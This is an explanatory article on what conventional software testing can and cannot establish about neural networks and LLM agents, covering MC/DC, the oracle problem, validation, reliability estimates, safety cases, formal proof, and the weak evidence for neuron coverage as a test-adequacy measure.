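# What traditional software testing methods can and cannot verify about learned systems

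## What software testing assumes and how learned systems differ

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* (2024), the IEEE Computer Society's handbook of accepted practice, stresses that a tester can try only a finite set of cases from a usually infinite range of inputs. Testing therefore depends heavily on how the tester chooses the cases, and also on how anyone decides whether a result is right. Engineers have good methods for doing both with programs that people write line by line. Several of those methods fail for learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data, such as image classifiers and chatbots. It is easiest to see which methods fail, and why, by comparing a learned system with a program small enough that all of them work.

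### A program that ordinary testing fits

Take a function that controls the doors of a train. Its specification, meaning a statement of required behaviour precise enough to decide whether a given output is acceptable, runs as follows. The function receives the train's speed in whole kilometres per hour, from 0 to 300, and a yes or no for whether the train is alongside a platform. It returns "open" if the speed is 0 and the train is alongside a platform. In every other case it returns "locked". A programmer might write:

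```
function door_command(speed, at_platform):
    command = "locked"
    if speed == 0 and at_platform:
        command = "open"
    return command
```

The tester starts from the specification, not the code. A common technique is to group inputs that the specification treats the same way (standing or moving, at a platform or not) and test one or two cases from each group. The tester writes down the required result for each case beforehand. The test oracle is whatever determines whether the actual result is correct. It can be a person or another program, but here it is the specification, because anyone can use it to find the right answer for any speed.

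After running the tests, the tester measures code coverage, the share of the program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercised. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for aviation software, insist that coverage is a measure and not a way of testing. Code that the tests never reached may mean that a test is missing, that nobody wrote down a requirement, or that the program does something nobody asked for. Writing tests from the code itself is a poor way to fill these gaps. Such tests cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot, since the code contains no trace of it, and they tempt the tester to accept whatever the code produces as correct.

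Some coverage criteria are stricter than others, and the door function is enough to show the differences. The table lists four tests, the required result of each, and what three faulty versions of the function would return.

| Test | Speed | At platform | Required | Fault: "or" typed for "and" | Fault: speed check left out | Fault: "speed < 10" for "speed == 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | open | open | open | open |
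| 2 | 0 | no | locked | open (wrong) | locked | locked |
| 3 | 40 | yes | locked | open (wrong) | open (wrong) | locked |
| 4 | 1 | yes | locked | open (wrong) | open (wrong) | open (wrong) |

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Test 1 alone achieves that, and all three faulty versions pass it. Branch coverage, which Hayhurst and colleagues call decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve it and catch the mistyped "or", but the version that ignores speed still passes, even though it lets the doors open at 40 km/h.

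Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap. A decision is the whole expression after "if", and its conditions are the parts joined by "and" or "or". On top of branch coverage, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the platform, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the speed. The two tests in each pair give different results, so these three tests suffice. In general, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests.

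Testing every combination of *n* conditions takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> tests, so two conditions need four. Hayhurst and colleagues list two decisions with 36 conditions or more in the code of five airborne units. At a hundred tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation rules call for in the most critical software, would need a minimum of 37 tests.

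The first three tests achieve 100% MC/DC but still miss the last fault in the table. Test 4 finds it because it uses a value right next to a boundary. Experienced testers choose such values because mistakes cluster there, not because they increase coverage. If test 3 had used 1 km/h instead of 40, the first three tests would have caught all three faults with the same 100% coverage.

### What a passed test establishes

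Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need, whether or not anyone wrote those needs down. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the engineer Barry Boehm with a short version from 1984, in which verification answers "am I building the product right?" and validation answers "am I building the right product?" The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, treats verification as support for a conclusion that software is valid in its 2002 guidance on software validation, and expects trials in simulated or real use as well. The door function shows why verification alone is not enough. Its specification does not mention which side of the train the platform is on, so a perfectly verified function could open the doors onto the opposite track, and no test based on the specification would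 find this.

Verification by testing is also limited because hardly any useful program has few enough inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, running them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. His well-known conclusion was that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is an exaggeration if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are few enough. The door function has 301 speeds and two platform states, so 602 tests would prove it correct relative to its specification.

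Because testing the multiplier exhaustively would take 10,000 years, Dijkstra argued, anyone who treats it as a black box can only sample its behavior and may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that the only hope is to take the mechanism's internal structure into account. Engineers do this all the time without remarking on it. For example, a test at 40 km/h counts as evidence about 41 km/h because a reader of the code can see that a single comparison handles both speeds. Much of the confidence that a small test suite earns comes from reading the code in this way rather than from the tests.

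Reading the program this way also makes changes manageable. Suppose the railway adds a requirement that the driver must first release the doors. The programmer adds a third condition to the decision, works out which other parts of the program use the result (the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* calls this impact analysis), and then reruns the old tests with the release switched on, expecting the old answers. A regression test is a test rerun after a change to check that behaviour which was acceptable before still is. Such tests are needed because changes can introduce defects. The FDA traced 242 recalls of medical devices between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, and in 192 of them the defect was introduced by a change made after the product's first release.

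### When nobody knows the right answer

Everything so far assumes that someone can tell a right output from a wrong one. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that this assumption fails for some programs, which she called "non-testable". One example is a simulation of the airflow around a wing that nobody has built. If the engineers already had the correct figures, they would not need the program. The difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct is now called the oracle problem.

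Weyuker discussed a partial remedy, the pseudo-oracle. A second team writes another program to the same specification, and both programs run on the same inputs. If the outputs disagree, at least one program is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes two drawbacks, which are the overhead of the extra runs and the possibility that independent programmers make the same mistake. Testers of an airflow simulation don't know the right answers in advance, but they have equations that fully specify what would make an answer right. For learned systems, testers often lack both the answers and such a specification.

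### Networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple fixed operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative value with zero. The function the network computes depends on its weights, which can number from thousands to many billions.

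Training sets the network's weights. For a classifier, people collect examples labeled with the right answers. An algorithm runs the network on these examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Programmers write the algorithm and choose the data, but nobody writes the rule the finished network uses to classify inputs.

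A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. To produce an answer, the surrounding program picks a token using the probabilities that the network computes, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An LLM agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a web search or a database, and reads their results. The harness is the conventional code around the model that runs the tools, keeps memory and enforces permissions. A trajectory is a log of one run that records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations in order.

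### A traffic-sign classifier beside the door function

Suppose a network receives a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels from a car's camera and returns one of 43 types of traffic sign. Its specification might require it to return "stop" if the picture shows a stop sign. This looks like the rule for the doors, but the difficulty is in defining when a picture "shows" a stop sign. People can decide this for most single pictures, but nobody has a complete rule that covers all of them, with every amount of snow, glare, rust and graffiti.

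Once a person has labelled a picture, it has an expected value, and in this respect the classifier is easier to test than Weyuker's programs. But testers have no rule for extending a test result from the labelled pictures to the rest. Pictures of this size, with one byte for each colour of each pixel, come in 2<sup>24,576</sup> variants. Most of them are meaningless noise, but nobody can precisely describe the ones that are not. Testers therefore cannot divide the pictures into groups and be confident that one snowy stop sign stands for the others, as 40 km/h stood for 41.

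In practice, a set of labelled pictures serves as both specification and oracle. Seca (2021) notes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that the data do not always represent the problem correctly. If all the test photographs were taken on sunny afternoons, a system can score perfectly and still fail at night. A wrong answer can also pass the test if it matches a wrong label.

Coverage loses its meaning in a different way. In a train's control software, an inspector can point to the line that keeps the doors shut at speed. A classifier's code consists of loops that multiply and add, and the loops are the same for every picture. Any single photograph will execute practically every statement, even if the weights are random numbers. Branch coverage hardly helps, because although a unit that replaces negative sums with zero contains a small decision, no one wrote that decision to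 meet a requirement about stop signs.

Ordinary tests of this code are still worth running because they can catch errors such as a loading routine that swaps red and blue. But as Seca observes, the resulting behaviour can be wrong even when the learning algorithm has no bugs. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) covers bugs in the data, the learning program and the underlying framework, and calls for new criteria for when testing is sufficient. One attempt at such a criterion is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage does not let engineers work out a program's behaviour from its structure, as Dijkstra wanted, because an engineer can read every weight in the network and still be unable to see how it will handle the next picture.

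Changes also work differently in learned systems. If the classifier misreads stop signs with stickers on them, there is no condition in the code to correct, so the developers add pictures of such signs and retrain it. Training adjusts weights that all 43 sign types share, so the repair can unintentionally change the answer for a speed limit sign. Impact analysis can then establish little more than that any answer may have changed. The developers should rerun the old pictures, but they have no structural grounds for choosing a few relevant ones or for assuming that the answers for pictures outside the suite stayed the same.

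Some accounts add that learned systems are unpredictable from one run to the next. *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, for example, concludes that such systems have no defined expected values to test against, because their output for the same input can change over time as they learn. This applies to systems that keep learning in use, but not to a classifier with frozen weights, which for most purposes returns the same answer to the same picture every time.

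*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that identical requests to a language model can produce inconsistent outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from token choice. The paper also argues that a different model, a new setting or a reworded prompt each creates a new system under test, where a conventional tester would see a minor adjustment. Two differently worded answers may both be acceptable, so comparing the output with a stored text is rarely a good oracle.

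They propose judging a batch of runs instead of a single one. A strict requirement, such as following a given data format, would fail on one violation in the batch, while a soft one, such as politeness, could pass on a majority. None of the three popular open-source tools they examined combined repeated runs in this way. A batch is more likely than a single run to reveal a violation, but it can still miss one. If a model breaks the format in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, a single run passes 90% of the time and a batch of ten passes about 35% of the time.

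An agent combines both kinds of software. For example, a shop's refund agent might have a harness that blocks any payment over $100 unless a manager has approved it. Like the train door check, this is a decision with two conditions, and three tests give it MC/DC. If the check is correct and every payment passes through it, it will block unapproved payments over $100 whatever text the model produces. Those tests don't show whether the model will request the refund for the right customer. Trials on sample complaints provide some evidence of that, but only for complaints like the samples, and the shop's customers may write something different.

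## The main views of what tests can establish

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures correctly. Engineers disagree about what this result establishes and what else to do before the classifier goes into a car. Some would adapt conventional testing methods to networks. Others think a network has no specification to meet, so they would ask whether it is useful enough. Still others would estimate how often it will fail on the road, document an argument that it is safe, or prove mathematically that it has certain properties.

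### Adapting conventional methods

Coverage is useful for conventional software because a fault can be in code that the tests never run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number. Random tests will almost certainly miss that number, but a coverage report will show that one branch never ran. The paper describes the same danger in neural networks. A network that sorts pictures into cars and faces might have one neuron (the usual name for a unit) that responds to noses and another that responds to red. If the network mistakes a red-nosed face for a car, testers will find out only if their pictures happen to include such a face, like a clown's.

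On one view, testers should keep the idea of coverage but count the neurons that tests activate instead of the statements they execute. The argument is that a network's rules lie in its weights, not in code that a programmer wrote, and that a rule no test has exercised may hide a mistake, just as an unexecuted branch may. Engineers can apply this measure because they can record which neurons each input activates.

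Pei and colleagues extend the same reasoning to choosing tests and judging results. They take several networks trained for the same task and look for pictures on which the networks disagree, since at least one of them is then probably wrong. This is Weyuker's pseudo-oracle with networks in place of hand-written programs. Their tool starts with an ordinary unlabelled picture and uses calculus to find pixel changes that would make the networks' answers differ more and activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. It makes a small change in that direction and repeats. This search doesn't work on most conventional programs, because their outputs tend to jump instead of changing smoothly with the input.

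Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) make the corresponding case for MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. They treat each complex feature in a network's later layers, such as a wheel, as a decision, and the simpler features that it combines, such as edges, as its conditions. The tests must show that each simpler feature can independently change the complex one. They wanted a standard of intermediate difficulty, because neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy (a few training pictures can be enough to reach 100%) and at least one stricter measure takes too much computation.

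For LLM agents, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, propose testing the trajectory, because many failures do not show in the final answer. The refund agent might pay the right amount after opening another customer's file. A wrong decision at step 7 may have no visible effect until step 50. Huo and colleagues want new measures that cover which tools the agent chose and what it kept in memory, because statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score (the share of deliberately inserted faults that a test suite detects) do not. They also want testers to cause faults in the agent's environment, such as a tool timing out, and observe how the agent responds. Engineers have long used this technique, called fault injection, on conventional systems.

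This version of the approach uses trajectories instead of neurons, so it can be applied to any agent, even one whose developer has no access to the model's weights. Huo and colleagues concede that there is no accepted standard yet for how much of this testing is enough.

### Treating the problem as validation

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building products around learned models, begins from a question that coverage leaves open. If someone calls a model correct, correct with regard to what? His argument runs as follows:

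1. Software is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, and verification is the comparison between the two.
2. Developers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot write the specification, because the problem is too complex or because nobody knows the rules.
3. Without a specification, nobody can verify the model.
4. People can still judge whether the model's predictions, mistakes included, are good enough for a particular use.
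5. That judgment is validation, so evaluating a model is validation and not verification.

He contrasts a function that returns the date after a given date with one that looks for signs of cancer in medical images. If the date function is wrong for a single day, nobody would praise it as 99% accurate. Its developers would call the error a bug, even if they decided it wasn't worth fixing. Everyone expects the cancer function to make some mistakes, and one wrong prediction is no reason to reject it. He therefore recommends avoiding the phrase "model bug".

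Testing a learned system differs from testing traditional software because no rule settles what the answer should be, and labelled examples are at best a partial specification. Randomness doesn't explain the difference, since repeating a test on a model with frozen weights doesn't show whether its answer about a patient is correct.

Kästner asks whether a model fits its purpose rather than whether it is correct. Newton's laws of motion give wrong answers near the speed of light, but engineers rely on them at everyday speeds because they know roughly where the laws stop working. Users of a model likewise need to know roughly where it stops working, and which mistakes matter. They can't learn this from accuracy alone. If one in 2,000 people screened has cancer, a model that always predicts "no cancer" is right 99.95% of the time but misses every case.

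Kästner compares training a model to requirements engineering, because both infer general rules from particular observations. Requirements engineers interview users, weigh conflicting needs against legal and safety constraints, and write a specification that fits as well as possible. Programmers then implement it. On this comparison, the trained model is itself the specification, and turning it into running software is a routine step that developers can automate and test in the ordinary way. Asking whether the training data were representative is much like asking whether the engineer interviewed everyone affected. Kästner points out that the comparison is imperfect in one respect: people can't read most models and object to them as they can with a written specification, so validating a model is harder.

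*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes a framework for deriving requirements on a learned system from the needs of the people it affects. Learned systems are not unique in these respects. Kästner observes that complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts.

### Estimating how often the system fails

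Anyone deciding whether a model is good enough will want to know how often it goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked this about conventional software such as flight controls, but their argument does not depend on how the program was produced.

One view is that testing should measure how often software fails. Its proponents note that engineers in many industries already state acceptable risk in numbers, and they see no good reason to exempt software. They argue that no one can simply assume a complex program is free of design faults, and that people on board a vehicle that relies on the program care about how often those faults cause a failure. They therefore want testers to run the software on inputs that are statistically representative of its use and count the failures.

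The best-known reliability requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, or 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. Such requirements can look absurd, but Littlewood and Strigini defend this one with a short calculation. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the requirement has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

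Reliability engineers estimate how strong the evidence from a given sample of tests is, whereas Dijkstra saw no hope in sampling a black box. Their approach is attractive for neural networks and language models because it does not require anyone to interpret the weights. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies it to learned components and connects the estimates to a safety argument for the whole system.

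A failure rate describes a product in a particular environment, so a rate measured on Californian roads is poor evidence about the rate on Norwegian roads in January. Somebody also has to recognise each failure, which brings back the oracle problem. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. As a result, doubts about whether the test equipment and the oracle were trustworthy had become more important.

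In 1993 they found no method that could show that complex software met the most demanding requirements, and in 2011 they thought this basic message still held. They regard such a finding as useful because a regulator who knows that the evidence falls short can refuse the system, or can openly accept a higher risk as a political decision, instead of claiming that the technical evidence proves more than it does.

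### Assuring the process and the surrounding system

Aviation authorities handled the same problem differently. Under DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, certification depended on how developers had built and checked the software, and the most critical functions needed the most rigorous work, including MC/DC. In Littlewood and Strigini's unkind paraphrase, the authorities demand a very low failure probability, admit that nobody can demonstrate it, and settle for an insufficient method. Some people called this a caricature. Others argued that certifying software without demonstrating 10<sup>-9</sup> is right, since nobody can demonstrate it.

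A good argument supports that reply. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or changing it, not because it wears out, as the FDA's recall figures illustrate. A disciplined process gives people repeated chances to catch such mistakes, and a well-designed system can contain the ones they miss. Records of how a team worked, and of how the system limits the damage from a failure, are therefore evidence of safety even where nobody can measure the failure rate. In a learned system, mistakes can also enter through the data, so the European aviation regulator asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about data, training and generalisation, in addition to the usual software evidence.

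*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) turned this view into a method for learned components. The method centres on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Its premise is that a safety case for an autonomous system needs justified confidence in the system's learned parts. AMLAS provides reusable patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence during development. Its six stages cover the scope of the assurance, the safety requirements for the model, the data, the training, the verification of the trained model and its deployment.

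A safety case for the sign classifier might claim that the training pictures include every kind of weather the car may drive in, and that a misread sign has limited consequences because the car also uses a map. The second claim is about the whole car rather than the network. The same York research programme later published guidance, called SACE, for that wider argument. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as an eight-stage process that sits above AMLAS and considers the whole system in its environment.

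The usual objection is that following good practice does not measure the product itself. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter practices for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that its users still could not agree on what following those practices allowed them to claim about a product. Kästner notes that a good process prevents some sloppy mistakes but does not guarantee a good result. A safety case partly answers this objection because developers have to write down each claim beside its evidence, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest step.

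### Proving stated properties

Supporters of formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has a stated property) argue that people can state some requirements precisely, even if nobody will ever write down everything a classifier should do. A proof that a system meets such a requirement covers every input the requirement applies to, including inputs no tester has tried. They conclude that developers should state and prove any requirement whose violation would do serious harm.

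*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) discusses a property called local robustness. A network has this property for a picture it labels "stop" if no change to the picture below a chosen size alters the label. Stating the property doesn't require a definition of a stop sign. A verification tool either proves the property or returns a counterexample, which is a slightly altered picture that receives a different label. Where an exact answer would take too much computation, some tools calculate bounds on it, and others give a result with a statistical margin of error.

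Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, recommend starting with a requirement for the whole system. It is very hard to define a pedestrian in pixels, but easy to require that an automatic braking system keep a minimum distance from any object ahead. Engineers can then work back from that requirement to what they need from the network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues apply similar thinking to much more capable AI. They call for a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to that model.

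A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its model of the world. If the model of the braking system assumes dry roads, the proof does not cover icy ones. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves.

### Where the views are compatible

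The table applies each approach to the classifier's 9,900 correct answers.

| Approach | What the result shows | What its supporters would want next |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting conventional methods | The classifier mostly copes with the rules that these pictures exercise | Pictures that activate the neurons still inactive |
| Validation | How well the classifier fits these examples | A judgment on whether drivers can live with mistakes like the other 100 |
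| Estimating reliability | An error rate of about 1%, if the pictures are representative of driving | Confirmation that they are, and a larger sample |
| Assurance | Support for one claim in a safety case | Evidence about the data, the training and how the car handles a misread sign |
| Proof | Nothing certain about any other picture | Properties precise enough to prove |

A developer could accept all the views in the table. Four of the six researchers who adapted MC/DC to neural networks also worked on the survey by Huang and colleagues. That survey presents testing as a complement to proof, because testing needs less computation and can supply evidence for a safety case. Huo and colleagues pair their trajectory tests with human review of high-stakes decisions and a procedure for rolling back a bad deployment.

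Even the disagreement over specifications is smaller than it looks. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* gives the example of a bank's credit-screening model. If the model denies someone a loan and that person's income then falls, it should still deny the loan. The bank can check this without knowing who deserves a loan. So tests can show that a model breaks a rule everyone accepts, even if the model lacks a full specification, as Kästner argues.

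The approaches disagree more seriously about which tests to run. Pei and colleagues search for unusual inputs, whereas a reliability estimate needs inputs that occur as often in the tests as they do in use. A search tool might produce a thousand misread pictures of a kind that a car meets once in a century, while testing on a thousand ordinary pictures might miss a fault that matters every winter. A team can run both suites, but merging the results into one percentage would be a mistake.

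To reconcile measurement with good practice, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating careful development as evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than as evidence that it fails less often than some stated rate. The door function is small enough that we can realistically hope it has no faults, but a classifier that has already misread 100 pictures cannot be faultless. Careful development can therefore still count as this kind of evidence for the conventional code around the model, but not for the model itself.

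### The factual questions that divide them

Some of the remaining disagreement is about words, such as whether to call a wrong prediction a bug. The rest depends on matters that people can investigate:

- Do test suites that activate more neurons find more of the mistakes that matter? The analogy between neurons and lines of code is of little use to testers if they don't.
- How much of what people want from a learned system can they state precisely, whether as a property of one network, a relation between several answers or a set of written rules for an agent? The larger the share, the less Kästner's second premise excludes. Supporters of proof also need tools that can handle networks of the size that companies use.
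- How much of the harm that an agent could do can ordinary, testable checks in the harness prevent, whatever the model produces?
- After developers retrain or replace a model, how much do the old test results still tell them?
- Do failure rates measured before release match the rates in use?
- Do products fail less often when their developers follow a certification standard? For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence either way in 2011.

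## Does neuron coverage show how thoroughly a network has been tested?

Neuron coverage measures how many of a network's neurons a test suite activates, much as line coverage measures how many lines of a program it runs. Neuron coverage tends to rise when test inputs become more varied, but its link to the number of mistakes found has been weak or absent in most experiments since 2017. Trying to raise it can even make a search find fewer mistakes.

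### The formula and its threshold

To compute neuron coverage, a tester chooses a threshold *t*, runs every input in the test suite and records the output of every neuron. Write *N* for the set of neurons, *T* for the test suite and out(*n*, *x*) for the output of neuron *n* on input *x*. Then

```
coverage(T) = |{ n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T }| / |N|
```

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. Outputs in different layers can be on very different scales, so testers usually rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before they apply the threshold.

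Neuron coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network in which one input pushes four neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75. Coverage for that input is 4/6 (0.67) with a threshold of 0 and 1/6 (0.17) with a threshold of 0.75.

The choice of threshold has an even larger effect in real networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured coverage in eight of them, using suites of 100 ordinary pictures. On average, the pictures covered 85.61% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.20% at 0.75. A developer could therefore describe the same suite as nearly complete or barely begun, and the concept of neuron coverage provides no way to decide which description is right.

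### Finer measures

Other researchers kept the idea but replaced the single cut-off. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, describe the best-known alternatives:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Split the range of outputs that each neuron had on the training data into *k* sections, and count the share of all sections that the tests reach |
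| Boundary coverage | The share of regions outside those ranges, above or below, that the tests reach |
| Strong activation coverage | The same, but only for the regions above |
| Top-k coverage | The share of neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test |
| Sign-sign coverage | The share of neuron pairs in adjacent layers for which two tests show that a change of sign in the first neuron alone goes with a change of sign in the second |
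| Surprise coverage | The share of a range of "surprise" scores that the tests reach |

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 8 during training, and the tester splits this range into four equal sections. Three tests give outputs of 1, 3 and 9. The first two outputs fall in different sections, so the tests cover two of the four. The 9 is above the range, so it counts towards boundary and strong activation coverage. The tests might still reveal nothing wrong, since an unusually high output is not necessarily wrong.

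Sign-sign coverage comes from Sun and colleagues' adaptation of MC/DC. It requires two inputs between which the first neuron changes sign while every other neuron in its layer keeps the same sign. Checking this means comparing every pair of tests, and Chen and colleagues left the criterion out of their main experiments because it was too slow for large networks.

Surprise coverage uses a different measure, surprise adequacy, which is how much the network's activations on an input differ from its activations on the training data. One version estimates how likely the input's activations in a chosen layer are, given those of training examples in the predicted class. Another uses distances between activations, comparing the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the same class with the distance from that example to its nearest neighbour in another class. The tester then divides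 the range of scores into sections and counts how many the test suite reaches.

### How DeepXplore raises coverage

DeepXplore is the tool with which Pei and colleagues search for pictures that make similar networks disagree. For traffic signs, the search would run like this:

1. Take an unlabelled picture that all the networks classify as "stop".
2. Pick one network at random to be the odd one out, and pick a neuron that no test has activated.
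3. Give the picture a score. Add up the other networks' confidence in "stop", subtract the odd network's confidence in "stop", and add the output of the chosen neuron.
4. Calculate how each pixel affects the score, discard changes that would make the picture unrealistic, and change the picture slightly in the direction that raises the score.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the networks disagree, then save the picture and update the record of active neurons.

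In symbols, if *c* is the original class, *F<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] is the confidence of network *k* in that class, *j* is the odd network and *f<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) is the output of the chosen neuron, the search maximises

```
score(x) = sum over k ≠ j of F_k(x)[c]  −  λ1 · F_j(x)[c]  +  λ2 · f_n(x)
```

The tester can raise λ1 to give more weight to changing the odd network's answer, or raise λ2 to give more weight to coverage. To keep pictures realistic, the tool can make only certain changes, such as brightening or darkening the whole picture, blocking one rectangle of it, or adding small black spots like dirt on a lens.

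Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, including reading handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malicious PDF files. Starting from 2,000 inputs each time, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, averaging about a second each on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a road but turned right into the guardrail when the tool darkened the picture slightly. Retraining three digit-reading networks on 100 of the generated pictures improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than retraining them on 100 pictures selected at random or produced by an existing attack method.

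So the search works, at least where the networks do not all share the same mistake, but it is harder to tell what neuron coverage contributes to it. Pei and colleagues show that ten random inputs execute 100% of a network's code while covering fewer than 34% of its neurons. Neuron coverage is therefore harder to max out than code coverage, but code coverage is a weak standard for comparison. They also show that neuron coverage responds to variety in the inputs. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two pictures of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, while two pictures of different digits had 45.9.

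The most direct test ran the search on digits with the coverage term off (λ2 = 0) and then on (λ2 = 1). In three experiments, turning it on reduced the number of disagreements found from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658, about 12% overall. Pei and colleagues argue that this count is a poor measure because a tool can produce endless variations on one mistake, and they say the pictures found with the coverage term were more diverse.

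Their point about counting is fair, but their measure of diversity isn't much better. It adds up the pixel differences between the new picture and the original. The tool could only brighten or darken pictures in this experiment, so a higher score means a larger change in brightness, which isn't evidence of a different underlying mistake.

### Whether more coverage means more mistakes found

Most of the later experiments use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The researchers who proposed the finer measures typically added adversarial examples to an ordinary test suite of the same size and observed that coverage rose. Chen and colleagues noticed that doubling the size of the suite might raise coverage by itself. In their test of an image classifier, 5,000 ordinary pictures gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial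 pictures raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.50%.

They then ran a larger study using test suites of the same size. For nine pairs of network and dataset, covering images, driving and speech, they built hundreds of suites with randomly varying shares of adversarial inputs and tested whether suites with a larger share had higher coverage. Combining the pairs with several ways of making adversarial inputs gave 29 cases. K-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more) with the share of adversarial inputs in only one case, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage reached the 0.4 threshold in five cases, the most of the five neuron-based measures. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial inputs lie in much the same regions as ordinary ones, so counting regions cannot distinguish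 them.

Surprise coverage did better. The likelihood-based version had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine pairs, and above 0.9 for a digit classifier. This is the most encouraging result in the literature on these measures, but it depends heavily on the upper limit the tester chooses for surprise, which is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs such as a photograph of an apple in a test of traffic signs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to leave out the most surprising tenth of inputs, the digit classifier's correlations fell from about 0.91 to between 0.08 and −0.23. They found no guidance on where to set the limit, and a tester with a new network would have no way of knowing which setting to trust.

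Harel-Canada and colleagues studied the effects of trying to raise neuron coverage. They modified two standard methods for making adversarial examples by adding a term that rewards evenly spread activity within a layer, which activates inactive neurons. They used different settings to generate 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each. They then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of pictures that fooled the network, for each combination of two attack methods, eight networks and four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both for the same network under the same attack.

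Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural. On automated scores of naturalness, 44 of 64 results showed this pattern and only 1 strongly supported coverage. The network's predictions for the altered pictures also shifted towards certain classes, because some classes activate more neurons than others. A test suite made this way could reach high coverage with odd-looking pictures that the network mostly assigns to a few labels.

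The negative correlations are strong evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of tests collected in another way. As Harel-Canada and colleagues increased the weight on their extra term from 0 to 100,000, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Part of this drop comes from making one search serve two goals, because a search that has to spread activity across neurons has less freedom to fool the network. The result fits the drop that Pei and colleagues saw when they switched their coverage term on. Harel-Canada and colleagues also limit their warning to coverage as an objective and do not call it useless. The study by Chen and colleagues is the better test of coverage as a measure, and its results for neuron-based measures were also mostly negative.

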